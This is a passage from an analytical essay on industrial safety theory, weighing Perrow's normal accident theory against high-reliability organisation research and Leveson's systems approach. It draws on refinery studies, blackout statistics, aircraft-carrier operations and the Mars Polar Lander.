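A huge number of dangerous combinations can have very few causes. In the device with 20 inputs, a fault that depends on four particular values will appear in 10¹⁶ of the 10²⁰ combinations, because the other 16 inputs can have any values. A tester who finds one of these combinations has found the fault, and correcting it makes all 10¹⁶ safe. Downer's conclusion that engineers learn little from each normal accident depends on the billions of fatal combinations being mostly separate problems. If many of them share a cause, engineers could learn a great deal from one accident.

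A large number of possible combinations therefore doesn't mean that a search must fail. When software has a known list of inputs, tests that are easy to run and a clear correct result, engineers can examine most of the combinations that have caused failures in the past. There is much less evidence that this works for physical plants, which nobody can run 20,000 times with different settings. A simulator can stand in for the plant, but it includes only the connections that its designers knew about. No list of inputs for the tanker Dauntless Colocotronis would have included a leak from an oil tank into the engine room.

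Even a failure that depends on a single condition can go unforeseen. Kuhn and colleagues point out that the Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because its horizontal velocity, higher than that of the earlier Ariane 4, made a numerical conversion fail. To find this fault, testers would have needed to try a velocity from the new rocket's flight path, but not to combine it with any other condition.

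## Do complex and tightly coupled systems have more accidents?

Perrow's theory implies that systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled should have more system accidents than systems that are linear or loosely coupled. Researchers could test this against accident records, but few have tried. *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) reported "very few tests" of the theory since Perrow's book came out in 1984.

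For a fair test, a researcher would have to measure complexity and coupling from a system's design, without looking at its accident record. They would also have to separate system accidents from component failure accidents and compare only systems that could do similar kinds of harm. The Norwegian research institute SINTEF, in *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, lists the objection that Perrow's two concepts are too vague for such a test.

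Perrow himself admitted in a footnote that he might have placed some industries on his chart based on a rough idea of how often they had system accidents. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes the footnote in full. If air traffic control had few such accidents, he might have assumed that it "must" be fairly simple or loosely coupled, then looked for evidence of that. He saw no way to avoid "this possible circularity", because he had developed the scheme from the same cases. He suggested that others test it on systems he had not covered, using stricter concepts.

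### Accidents at refineries

Frederick Wolf came closest to doing this, by comparing oil refineries. Sammarco (2005) describes the method in *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of process units, the pipes that link them, and the nodes where pipes and units meet and where operators monitor and control flow, pressure and temperature. He used the number of each, along with knowledge of the refining process, to calculate an index of complexity that represented the largest number of states the plant could be in. Such an index rises very fast as a plant grows, because each added valve multiplies the number of possible states.

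Wolf found that refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material. This is the best direct evidence for Perrow's theory. Wolf based his measure of complexity on the plants themselves, and refineries handle similar materials, so the plants were comparable.

But an index based on the number of units, pipes and nodes also measures size. A refinery with twice as many pipes has twice as many places to leak, even if its failures never interact. Measuring how fast accidents increase with size could help separate the two explanations. Doubling the number of parts should roughly double the accidents if single failures cause them, but roughly quadruple them if pairs of failures do, because 100 parts make 4,950 pairs and 200 parts make 19,900. Wolf's result supports Perrow only to the extent that complex refineries had more accidents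 than their size would explain.

Most releases are also not system accidents in Perrow's sense, since a single corroded pipe can cause a release. Researchers have little choice but to count releases because system accidents are so rare. Suppose complex plants have one system accident in every 1,000 years of operation and simpler plants have one in every 2,000. Researchers who followed 70 complex plants for five years would cover 350 plant-years and most likely find no system accidents. They would need to follow 400 plants of each kind for 50 years to expect 20 system accidents in the complex group and 10 in the simpler one. Even then, if the two kinds were equally safe, the complex plants would have at least 20 of the 30 accidents by chance about one time in 20.

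Wolf (2002), in *Normal accident theory validated*, studied another possible cause, the resources available to a refinery. In a sample of 70 American refineries from 1993 to 1997, he found a link between these resources and how often a refinery accidentally released hazardous substances. The link was statistically significant (p = .01), meaning that one at least this strong would appear about one time in a hundred if resources made no difference. The p-value doesn't measure how large the effect was.

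Wolf concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the process itself. For example, a manager who cuts spare staff and equipment removes slack that the chemical process allows. This supports Perrow's theory by connecting coupling with accidents, but it also makes the theory harder to distinguish from the view that bad management causes accidents, since the same budget cut could be evidence for either.

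### A simulated lighting system

Sammarco, who worked on mining safety for the US government, tested whether complexity makes a system harder for its operators to understand, which is an earlier step in the argument. He used a simulated office lighting system with sensors for movement, daylight and the door. The system adjusted two groups of lights automatically unless the user overrode it.

Sammarco began with the system's requirements, which specify how its outputs should depend on its inputs. Software then drew a graph of these requirements, in which each point was a variable and each arrow showed that one variable depended on another. He calculated 15 measures of the graph. One of them, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through it, so a simple chain scores 1. Others counted how many variables depended on a given variable, or how many controlled it.

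Thirty-two volunteers did three sets of tasks, each on a simpler and a more complex version of the system. Half used the versions in the opposite order so that practice would not favour either one. All the volunteers rated how predictable, observable and usable the system was on a scale from 1 to 5, and observers' notes on what they did and said also counted towards the scores. Sammarco discarded the data from four people who had given nearly everything top marks even though the observers saw them struggling.

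The median predictability score was between 2.4 and 2.7 for the complex version and between 4.3 and 5 for the simpler one. Observability and usability differed in the same direction, but by less. Five of the 15 measures passed Sammarco's threshold for tracking the scores. Their correlations with the weighted combination of measures that best matched the scores were modest, ranging from 0.27 to 0.54 (for cyclomatic complexity).

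These results partly answer the charge of circularity, because they show that an engineer can measure some of Perrow's marks of complexity before the system is built. But the study covered only three of those marks and did not measure coupling. It also didn't look at accidents. People who find a system confusing may make more mistakes or may take more care, and a test with an office light gives little idea of which would happen at a chemical plant. Most of the volunteers had technical jobs, which Sammarco thought made them less likely to find fault with the system, so other people might have found the complex version even harder.

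### Does Perrow's chart match the accident records?

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with the safety records of whole industries and found a poor match. Aircraft and nuclear weapons are in the corner where Perrow expects system accidents, yet airlines have very few accidents, and no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years. Mining is much lower on the chart but has always been dangerous. They also object that Perrow rates manufacturing as safe although refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates. This objection is mistaken, because Perrow puts chemical plants in the dangerous corner.

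An industry can have many fatal accidents with simple causes, so its total number of accidents is a poor test of Perrow's theory. In *Normal Accidents*, he looked at a selection of mining accidents and found that none were system accidents. In one, a bulldozer backed over a worker at a uranium mine in Wyoming. He accepts that gas and pressure can move through a mine in ways nobody could anticipate, but he thinks miners can usually seal off the affected area.

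Leveson and colleagues also argue that comparing the likelihood of accidents makes sense only for systems with similar hazards. Perrow treats processes that transform materials as especially risky. Bakeries also transform materials, and he attributes their safety to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that no amount of complexity would make a bakery explode, because it contains nothing that releases much energy or poison. Perrow does partly separate complexity from danger, noting that universities are complex without being dangerous. But differences in death rates between industries reflect their hazards at least as much as their complexity.

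Leveson and colleagues' most useful criticism is that Perrow gives a whole industry one position on the chart, although engineers can choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. For example, he classes space missions as complex and tightly coupled, but they say that spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. They suspect that he generalised from American nuclear power, where the authorities had in effect required one basic design. They would classify systems by their engineering features and distinguish several kinds of coupling, such as coupling in time and coupling through shared data. Wolf's work on refineries supports their criticism, because plants in that single industry differed enough for him to compare them.

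A system's complexity and coupling can also change during an accident. SINTEF describes a gas blowout at Snorre A, a Norwegian offshore platform. The planners had not thought the well operation particularly complex. Once gas was coming up through the sea, the crew needed more drilling mud to control the well, but a supply ship might have ignited the gas. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but they had shut it down to avoid igniting the gas. SINTEF concludes that complexity and coupling may be less stable than Perrow implied. That seems right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who rates systems after their accidents will tend to find that all of them were complex.

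### Can the theory be wrong?

Perrow usually responds to good safety records by saying that he never claimed system accidents were common. This reply is more convincing for nuclear weapons than for airliners. Sixty years without an accidental detonation is strong evidence only against a rate higher than about one every 20 years, since at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none. The near misses that Scott Sagan collected do not settle the matter either because, as Leveson and colleagues observe, they can be read as proof of luck or of good defences. Airliners, however, have flown for so many hours that their low accident rate is good evidence of safety.

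Perrow also replies that industries change. In *Normal Accidents* he writes that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that engineers deliberately loosened the system's coupling, and conclude that its safety supports Perrow's arguments. This defence is reasonable if somebody can document the design changes, but it becomes circular again if the only evidence that an industry has loosened its coupling is that its accidents have stopped.

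Silvast and Kelman (2013) conclude in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that the theory does not appear to be falsifiable. However long a system runs without a normal accident, one could still happen later. An analyst can also change whether an accident counts as normal by redrawing the boundary of the system. In the earlier rental car example, the anti-theft device worked as designed if the system is just the car, but it interacted with the sea in a way nobody had planned if the system includes the ferry. Silvast and Kelman would still teach the theory because they think designers ignore it, even if it is a truism.

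Hopkins, in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), thinks the theory has little value for policy. He argues that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it is wrong in some crucial respects. He also argues that attempts to broaden it with ideas about power and interest groups have replaced the theory rather than extended it. In *Issues in safety science* (2014), he concludes that it fails to explain any real accident. The AWS outage, which came later, is closer to what Perrow described than Three Mile Island was, but one good example in four decades does little to show that the category is large. A small category could still deserve attention if the accidents in it were catastrophic, but Perrow himself excluded Bhopal, Chernobyl and Fukushima, which weakens that defence.

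Silvast and Kelman are right about the claim that an accident will happen sooner or later, because it sets no deadline. Claims about rates are easier to refute. In 1981, Perrow forecast about sixteen serious accidents or near-accidents in 400 reactor-years. If he was right, there was only about a 2% chance of eight or fewer, so a count that low would have been good evidence against his forecast, provided somebody had defined "serious" beforehand.

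Perrow's claim that complex, tightly coupled systems have more system accidents could also be proved wrong. One person could rate the complexity and coupling of several hundred similar plants from their drawings, while another, who had not seen the ratings, sorted the plants' accidents into system accidents and component failures. If the complex, tightly coupled plants had no more system accidents than the others after a correction for size, that would be strong evidence against the claim. So would evidence that plants kept having system accidents at the same rate after engineers had loosened their coupling.

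### What the sizes of blackouts show

Power grids fail often enough to provide some of the data that other industries lack. Perrow's chart shows them as tightly coupled but mostly linear, so blackouts are better evidence about how far failures can spread than about whether anyone could have foreseen them.

Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, studied blackout reports from 1984 to 2006. Companies had to report a blackout if, for example, it cut off more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more. Above a certain size, the frequency of blackouts followed a power law, in which the probability of a blackout larger than x is proportional to x^(−α). For the power lost in the western grid, α was 0.98, so blackouts larger than 10x were about a tenth as common as blackouts larger than x.

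Most familiar quantities, such as people's heights, have far fewer extremes than this. Suppose that reportable blackouts start at 300 megawatts:

| Chance that a reportable blackout exceeds | Power law with α = 1 | Exponential decline, averaging 300 megawatts above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 megawatts | 1 in 10 | 1 in 8,100 |
| 30,000 megawatts | 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10⁴³ |

Blackouts ten times as large happen a tenth as often, so if cost rises in proportion to size, they do about as much harm in total as the smaller ones. If cost rises faster than size, the largest blackouts do the most harm. Carreras and colleagues estimated that in the western grid, blackouts of more than 1,000 megawatts carried more risk than medium-sized ones. They remark that newspapers call such an event a "perfect storm" even when, statistically, people should expect one occasionally.

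The pattern also appears in the local networks that deliver power to customers. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) describes blackouts with a very high impact as "rare but inevitable", much as Perrow describes system accidents, and says the largest possible one has probably not happened yet. That conclusion extends a trend beyond the data, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat uncertain. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025), which used records from five American utilities, shows that the average cost of a large blackout is hard to estimate when the tail is this heavy. If a utility compared its average blackout cost before and after a reform, the result might mostly reflect the single worst blackout in each period.

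Researchers disagree about why blackouts follow a power law. In *Evidence for Self-Organized Criticality in a Time Series of Electric Power System Blackouts* (2004), Carreras, Newman and colleagues compared 15 years of blackouts with a model of a sandpile. As grains fall on the pile, its slope steepens until one more grain can start an avalanche of almost any size. On this view, growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits, and engineers strengthen it after each large blackout, but demand then catches up. This would support Perrow's argument, because a trivial fault could then black out a region, and some measures that prevent small blackouts could eventually make large ones more likely.

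The evidence for the sandpile model is weaker than that for the power law. *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions* analysed a similar series and questioned whether the model suits power grids. If engineers' responses to old blackouts affect later ones, the record should also show some correlation between blackouts over time. In their 2016 analysis, Carreras and colleagues found mild signs of this in the eastern grid but nothing conclusive in the western one.

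*Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* (Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart, 2020) offers a simpler explanation. City sizes also follow a power law, with an exponent close to the one the researchers estimate for American blackouts. When failed lines split a grid into islands, an island short of power must cut off customers roughly in proportion to its population, and that population depends mainly on the island's largest city. Blackouts would then vary enormously in size because cities do, even if the grid were not close to collapse. When the researchers made the cities in their simulation more even in size, the very large blackouts disappeared.

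Nesti and colleagues also simulated failures on a model of the German grid. Nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one separation of the network when lines were moderately loaded, and 90% did when lines were heavily loaded. Several lines can fail one after another before part of the grid breaks away, so these blackouts did not necessarily have a single cause. The German model was too small to reproduce the power law. But if city sizes explain the power law, it is not evidence of hidden interactions, and strengthening the grid would make large blackouts only modestly rarer. They suggest that investing in local generation and storage may be more effective, so that people can get through a blackout whatever caused it.

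## Can organisations catch failures that they did not foresee?

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky contrasted two strategies for dealing with danger. Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, as when a government bans a drug until its maker has proved it safe. Resilience is "the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers after they have become manifest", a definition quoted in Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*. For example, a household with its own generator can get through a blackout without knowing what caused it. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

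Hazard analysis is a form of anticipation, and the hazards it misses matter less if resilience can make up for them. As Dulac and colleagues point out, a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without knowing every way a ship might sink.

Wildavsky's case relies heavily on trial and error. According to Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Wildavsky wanted large numbers of people to take small risks, so that society could learn from the risks that turned out badly. This is a poor way to learn about reactors, because the first error could be a catastrophe. An organisation that runs a reactor has to catch a failure after it has started but before it does serious harm. High-reliability theory holds that some organisations are very good at this. High-reliability organisations run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents.

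### Landing aircraft on a ship

In the mid-1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin of the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations of this kind. They chose American air traffic control, the electricity company Pacific Gas and Electric, and two Navy aircraft carriers, the Carl Vinson and the Enterprise. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that they relied on close observation because a questionnaire is useful only to researchers who already know roughly what is going on.

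Aircraft carriers surprised Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts most. *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (1987) describes a crowded deck where a young crew handled bombs and refuelled aircraft while the engines were running. Almost the whole crew changed every forty months. Probably nobody in the Navy knew every task involved, and much of the knowledge existed only in the heads of people who would soon leave.

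To stop a landing aircraft, an aircraft carrier's crew has to set four arresting-gear engines for its weight and speed. If the setting is too heavy, the gear can pull the hook out of the aircraft. If it is too light, the aircraft can roll off the end of the deck into the sea. Separate teams set the engines by hand, people in two other places repeat the settings, and as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues noticed that experienced listeners paid little attention to the words but reacted almost at once to anything that did not fit the routine. Listening this way requires a clear sense of what normal sounds like, but not a list of everything that could go wrong.

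Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had a duty to stop flight operations if they saw a danger. Superiors might criticise the decision afterwards, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often publicly praised those who were right. Officers planned the next day's flights mostly by arguing with one another, and a superior gave a direct order only when they could not agree.

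These findings bear on Perrow's claim that a complex, tightly coupled system needs both central and local control, which he thought an organisation could hardly combine. A carrier formally has a steep hierarchy, but when the work became demanding, authority moved to the people with the most relevant knowledge, and it moved back afterwards. Dekker, Zimmermann and Woods (2022), in *High-reliability organizations invest in resilience*, report that the researchers called this "nested authority". It shows that the two kinds of control can exist in one organisation, but it does not remove Perrow's dilemma, because people still have to recognise when to switch.

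### From a lost tool to grounded aircraft

In 1999 the psychologist Karl Weick, with Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, turned such observations into a general theory. They argued that the best of these organisations share five habits, which together produce a state they called mindfulness. The Field Guide's *Organizing for High Reliability*, a summary of their paper, mentions a sailor who reported a lost tool on a carrier. A loose tool can wreck a jet engine, so the report grounded all the aircraft, and the sailor received a commendation. The habits come into play at different steps:

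1. **Noticing.** People who are preoccupied with failure treat any lapse as a possible sign of wider trouble. They count a missing tool as a failure although nothing has happened yet.
2. **Reporting.** The sailor has to expect thanks and not punishment. In another of the paper's examples, an engineer received champagne for owning up to a costly error.
3. **Interpreting.** People who are reluctant to simplify do not assume that the tool is probably in a locker. Those who are sensitive to operations also know what is happening at that moment, such as which aircraft are about to start their engines.
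4. **Passing the problem on.** Deference to expertise means that the decision goes to whoever knows most about the problem, whatever their rank.
5. **Containing.** An organisation committed to resilience keeps the error small and finds a way to carry on. Grounding the aircraft gives the crew time to find the tool.

Nobody had to predict which engine the tool would have damaged. Weick and his co-authors also argued that mindfulness can loosen tight coupling, whereas Perrow mostly treated coupling as a property of the technology. The example partly supports this argument, because stopping the flights added time between a small failure and its possible consequences.

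The theory still depends on a good deal of foresight, although mindfulness does not require a prediction of the exact sequence of events. For example, somebody had to know beforehand that loose tools are dangerous. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe (2007) class three of their five habits (preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify and sensitivity to operations) as ways to anticipate problems, and only the other two as ways to contain them. Rochlin and colleagues call the Navy's written procedures a "book of historical errors". Dulac and colleagues say that the stories and simulations from which these organisations learn sound much like a less rigorous hazard analysis.

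Having many people watch for errors helps only if they don't all miss the same ones. If each of twelve listeners independently notices half of all errors, all twelve will miss only one error in 4,096. But if they share a mistaken belief about what normal looks like, a thirteenth listener will probably miss the same errors. The operators at Three Mile Island had all learned never to let the cooling system fill completely, and the person who worked out what was wrong was a newcomer to the control room. According to Dekker and colleagues, Weick and his co-authors found that effective organisations guard against this by rotating people between jobs and recruiting some whose earlier experience is unusual.

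### Is there enough time?

Early detection prevents an accident only if people can finish responding before the harm occurs:

time to detect + time to decide + time to act < time to harm

Weick and Sutcliffe's main example is a fire that broke this condition. On the evening of 4 May 2000, firefighters began to burn 300 acres of Bandelier National Monument in New Mexico, to clear away dead wood and grass that might feed a larger fire. The fire was livelier than they had expected. Around midnight Mike Powell, who was in charge, sent the exhausted part of his crew down the mountain, which left six people to hold the fire. The next day went as follows:

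- **3:00 a.m.:** Powell asked the regional dispatch centre for twenty fresh firefighters by 7:00. The dispatcher would not approve this without a supervisor, who came in at 7:00.
- **7:30 a.m.:** The dispatch centre, which had stopped answering its telephone, picked up again. It refused to release a crew until somebody declared that the fire had escaped, and the two sides argued about who would pay.
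- **10:30 a.m.:** A helicopter arrived to drop water, but without a bucket.
- **11:00 a.m.:** The fresh crew arrived, two hours later than promised.
- **1:00 p.m.:** The fire escaped.

Two days later, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes. The damage came to about a billion dollars.

Powell had detected the problem ten hours before the fire escaped. Deciding and travelling took eight of those hours, and the new crew could not bring the fire under control in the remaining two. If they had come at 7:00, as he had asked, they would have had six hours. The dispatch centre's rule allowed help only after a fire had escaped, which made it almost impossible for help to arrive in time to prevent the escape. Better habits could have saved most of the lost time.

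They would have saved little in the Iberian blackout, where people had only seconds to act in the last stage, or at AWS, where the addresses disappeared before anyone could act. Three Mile Island fits the theory better, because detection took up almost all of the available time.

People also need to know of an action that will make things better. La Porte often cited the fact that the lowest-ranking seaman on a carrier can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues reply that the seaman can only stop a landing, not order one. A carrier usually has little other traffic around it, so an aircraft that flies on and tries again is almost always safe, even if the seaman was mistaken.

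The same action can be dangerous elsewhere. Leveson and colleagues describe pilots at busy airports who broke off a landing and came too close to aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. Neither the pilot nor an individual controller had enough information to prevent this, so somebody had to change the procedures or the runways. In Spain, the measures grid operators took to reduce the power swings helped to raise the voltage. A reactor is even harder to make safe, because it has to be cooled even after operators have shut it down.

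Giving authority to the person who first sees a problem works well if designers have provided an action that is safe whatever the problem is. Without such an action, a quick and confident response to a misunderstood failure can make it worse, which seems to be the most important limit on the theory. Leveson and colleagues note that operators who ignored their procedures have prevented some accidents and caused others, and that usually only hindsight shows whether doing so helped or harmed.

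### How well do these organisations perform?

The most detailed figures come from the arresting gear. In April 1987 an aircraft made the 250,000th landing on the Enterprise, by which time the crew had set the gear's engines about a million times. Rochlin and colleagues found no record of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong setting. Experienced staff thought that six or seven serious errors had occurred across the whole fleet in twenty years, and from this the researchers estimated that about one setting in a million was seriously wrong and went uncorrected.

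That record is impressive, but it doesn't show that the dozen listeners were responsible for it. The Navy did not record wrong settings that somebody corrected in time. If the teams set one engine in 1,000 wrongly, the checks must have caught 999 out of 1,000 errors. If they set only one in 100,000 wrongly, the checks caught just nine out of ten. The record of lost aircraft would be the same in both cases, but the first case would be far better evidence for the theory.

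Longer records have a similar problem. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy had 776 aircraft destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. But the Navy also adopted angled flight decks, better landing aids and different aircraft, and the figures are not adjusted for how much it flew. Dulac and colleagues add that carrier landings still have a relatively high accident rate compared with many other hazardous activities, so the carriers may have been remarkably safe for the work they did without being especially safe overall.

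Hospitals look like a better place to test the theory, because a researcher can compare many similar wards. But most errors come to light only if staff report them, and the theory predicts that good organisations report more. The Field Guide describes a 1996 study by Amy Edmondson in which better-led nursing units reported more errors, because their staff were more open about them. Suppose one ward makes 100 errors and reports 20% of them, while another makes 50 and reports 60%. The second ward makes half as many errors but files 30 reports to the first ward's 20, so a researcher who relied on reports would wrongly conclude that it makes more errors. It would be better to count harm that staff cannot easily overlook, such as deaths, although deaths also depend on how ill the patients were.

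Researchers also disagree about which organisations count as highly reliable. Roberts once proposed using the term for any organisation that had avoided catastrophe on tens of thousands of occasions when it could have failed. Dulac and colleagues object that almost any organisation would pass. A plant that could fail at any second has 86,400 opportunities to fail each day, so it could have a fatal accident every day and still qualify. They recommend using accident rates for a particular activity over a common period, which would also make organisations easier to compare.

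### Did the researchers choose easy cases?

Leveson and colleagues object that the Berkeley group picked organisations because they had been safe and then attributed that safety to their habits. Other organisations may have had the same habits and still had many accidents. Perrow makes the opposite complaint about accident investigators, that they study only the plants where something went wrong. Roberts concedes that most researchers in the field still choose their cases by outcome.

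Weick and Sutcliffe also study a failure, but they interpret it with hindsight. They list four planned fires that had escaped in the area in the previous two weeks among the signals that people near Bandelier should have heeded. Four escapes sound alarming, but judging their significance requires knowing how many other planned fires had not escaped. Weick and Sutcliffe blame the dispatcher for deferring to a supervisor instead of to the expert on the mountain. They also raise the remote possibility that other firefighters deferred too much to Paul Gleason, a famous firefighter who took over from Powell, and so stopped watching for themselves. Both explanations are plausible, but if either too little or too much deference can explain an accident, the theory needs a way to specify the right amount beforehand.

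The Enterprise, one of the ships in the original study, ran aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, while it was building its record on the flight deck. Dulac and colleagues cite the grounding as a sign of what combat does to reliability. According to Rochlin and colleagues, however, the ship was taking part in a difficult exercise that combined two normally separate ones, which may have been partly to blame. Roberts had noticed that the ship's navigation bridge worked under more formal rules than the flight deck, and she thought it would benefit from similar freedom to speak up. A single accident proves little, but this one fits Roberts's later admission that the researchers had studied only parts of larger organisations, and that those parts may not have been typical of the whole.

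Another objection is that these systems were loosely coupled. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft miles apart, and a carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. If so, Perrow would have predicted that these systems would be safe. But the Berkeley researchers saw severe time pressure and tight coupling on the flight deck.

Part of the disagreement comes from treating slack as a fixed feature of the equipment. Rochlin and colleagues describe units on carriers that normally worked below capacity so that they could take over if another unit failed. The organisation had created that slack and could lose it. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks to people and equipment increase. An organisation can therefore loosen its own coupling, but it has to keep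 paying for the spare time and people. That is easier for a navy in peacetime than for a company with competitors. Leveson and colleagues point out that in most of the organisations studied, safety was either the main goal or the reason the organisation existed.

### How much did the crews already know?

In a 1991 article that Leveson and colleagues quote, La Porte and Consolini wrote that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing". Leveson and colleagues think La Porte and Consolini concede the argument here, because a system that people understand so well is not interactively complex, and ordinary safety engineering can already reduce its risk.

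The carrier study suggests that organisations can catch some failures they did not foresee. Its crews understood their equipment well, but nobody understood all the ways in which their tasks depended on one another. This became clear during an attempt to install a computer system on the Carl Vinson, because the system needed almost complete knowledge of the ship's operations, and collecting it looked nearly impossible. But the crews had long practice at normal operations. They made between 600 and 1,000 engine settings on a busy day, so anything unusual stood out.

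New technology offers much less of this practice. Dulac and colleagues contrast the carriers with the space shuttle. Foam had been breaking off its fuel tank for two decades, and engineers still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, at least if a backup also failed. NASA had more than 3,000 waivers in force at any time, allowing the shuttle to fly with unresolved problems. In January 2003, debris struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Managers called the strike "almost in-family", meaning they thought they largely understood it, and the shuttle was lost.

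Weick and Sutcliffe rightly treat this as a dangerous simplification. But advice to treat every anomaly as a warning is hard to follow when there are 3,000 of them. If NASA had stopped for each one, the shuttle would never have flown. Managers needed to know which few could kill the crew, but they lacked the engineering knowledge to identify them. Mindfulness can make people examine a problem more closely, but it doesn't help them choose which problem to examine when nearly everything about the system is abnormal.

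Very safe systems produce few useful warnings. Dekker and colleagues explain that in moderately safe industries, minor incidents have much the same causes as accidents, so people can prevent accidents by studying incidents. Airlines have already removed most of the simple causes. Their remaining accidents tend to arise from combinations of normal work, which incident reports may not mention because nobody did anything unusual. Early detection may therefore help most in organisations that are not yet highly reliable.

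### Nuclear near misses and the argument with Perrow

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's normal accident theory with high reliability theory and largely sided with Perrow. The nuclear near misses Sagan collected can be read as proof of luck or of good defences. The false missile warnings from NORAD fit either reading, because safeguards helped cause the alarm as well as end it.

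Choosing between these readings requires knowing how often near misses occur and how likely the last protection is to fail. A record of successes provides little evidence about the second. Suppose there was one near miss a year for 30 years, and people caught them all. At 95% confidence, this shows only that the chance of failing to catch the next one is below about 10%, which is compatible with a disaster about every ten years. Showing by the same method that disasters happen less than once in 1,000 years would take about 3,000 near misses without a failure.

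In 1994, Perrow debated in print with La Porte and Rochlin whether good organisation can keep preventing system accidents. Both sides accepted that complexity and tight coupling can produce such accidents, and their positions are closer than they appear. Dekker and colleagues report that in 1996 La Porte thought the characteristics he had found might be necessary but not sufficient for high reliability, and that other organisations could not simply copy them. Perrow had always said that system accidents were rare. An organisation could catch nearly every unforeseen failure, as the Berkeley group hoped, and still eventually miss one, as Perrow expected.

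How much it matters that an organisation misses some failures depends on which ones it misses. Roberts describes later work by Paul Schulman and Emery Roe that separates events an organisation must rule out altogether, such as a release of radioactive material, from events that are bound to happen sometimes, such as power cuts, where the aim is to recover quickly. A grid operator who catches nine out of ten unforeseen failures does customers a great service, but the same success rate would be unacceptable for failures that could set off a nuclear weapon.

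## Can hazard analysis based on systems theory find the interactions in advance?

Catching failures after they start requires enough time and a safe action, and many plants offer neither. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, thinks engineers can find and remove many dangerous interactions while they are still designing a system. She accepts much of Perrow's diagnosis. In *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004), she wrote that engineers were building systems with interactions that nobody could fully plan for or guard against. She thought software had made this worse by letting engineers link many more parts together, and that methods focused on component failures could not keep up. But she does not accept that accidents in such systems are inevitable.

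### Designing interactions out

Dulac and colleagues, who include Leveson, think Perrow reached his conclusion because he considered only one way to make a system safer, adding redundant parts. They agree that redundancy adds complexity. Leveson gives the example of an experimental NASA aircraft with two versions of its computerised controls. Every software problem in its flight tests came from the program that managed the redundancy, while the much simpler control software worked perfectly.

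Engineers can instead replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, remove connections that the system does not need, or shape plugs so that they fit only the right socket. These changes need not add parts that could interact with the rest of the system. Dulac and colleagues also consider redundancy one of the most expensive and least effective ways to improve safety.

Their criticism is partly unfair, because Perrow also recommended redesigning systems with more linear interactions and looser coupling. They actually disagree with him about how often this is practical. Leveson has objected to Perrow's chart of industries because engineers choose how complex and how tightly coupled each design will be. Dulac and colleagues write that simpler, looser designs can usually achieve the same basic goals, but they give no evidence of how often. They also acknowledge that engineers choose complex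 designs because these often do more or run more efficiently. A company may not be able to afford a looser design if its competitors use tighter ones. Dulac and colleagues regard how much efficiency to give up for safety as a moral and political question, which engineers can inform but cannot settle.

They concede that engineers usually cannot predict every way an accident could happen in a complex system. They argue that engineers do not need to, because controlling one hazard can prevent a class of accidents that would involve that hazard.

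### Safety as a control problem

Leveson treats safety as a control problem. A controller, which may be a person or a program, sends commands to a process and receives feedback about it. It also has a process model, which is its picture of the process's current state. An operator's process model comes from training and instruments, while a program's consists of stored values. Accidents happen when the controllers fail to keep the system within safe limits, often because a process model is wrong. At Three Mile Island, for example, the operators cut back the pumps because they thought the reactor had plenty of water.

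On this view, an accident can happen even if every part works as specified. Reliability is the probability that a part will do what its specification requires, whereas safety is the absence of losses. A train that stops whenever its radio cuts out is unreliable but may be very safe. The anti-theft devices that disabled rental cars on ferries did so because they reliably did what their specification required.

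Leveson uses the term "system accident" for accidents that arise from interactions, even if nothing has failed, whereas Perrow's definition requires several failures. Her category is therefore much larger than Perrow's, which Hopkins dismissed as very small, but the accidents in hers were not necessarily hard to foresee.

### STPA and the Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander on 3 December 1999, during its descent. The spacecraft sent no data on the way down, so investigators had to infer the most likely cause. Each of its three legs had a sensor to detect contact with the ground, so that the software could shut off the descent engines on landing. When the legs unfolded, about 1,500 metres up, the jolt probably produced a brief false signal, which the software stored. At 40 metres, the software began to act on touchdown signals. It shut off the engines in response to the stored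 one, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour.

No part had broken. The sensors were known to react this way when the legs unfolded, and the software met its written requirements.

STPA, Leveson's method of hazard analysis, has four steps. For the lander, they would go roughly like this:

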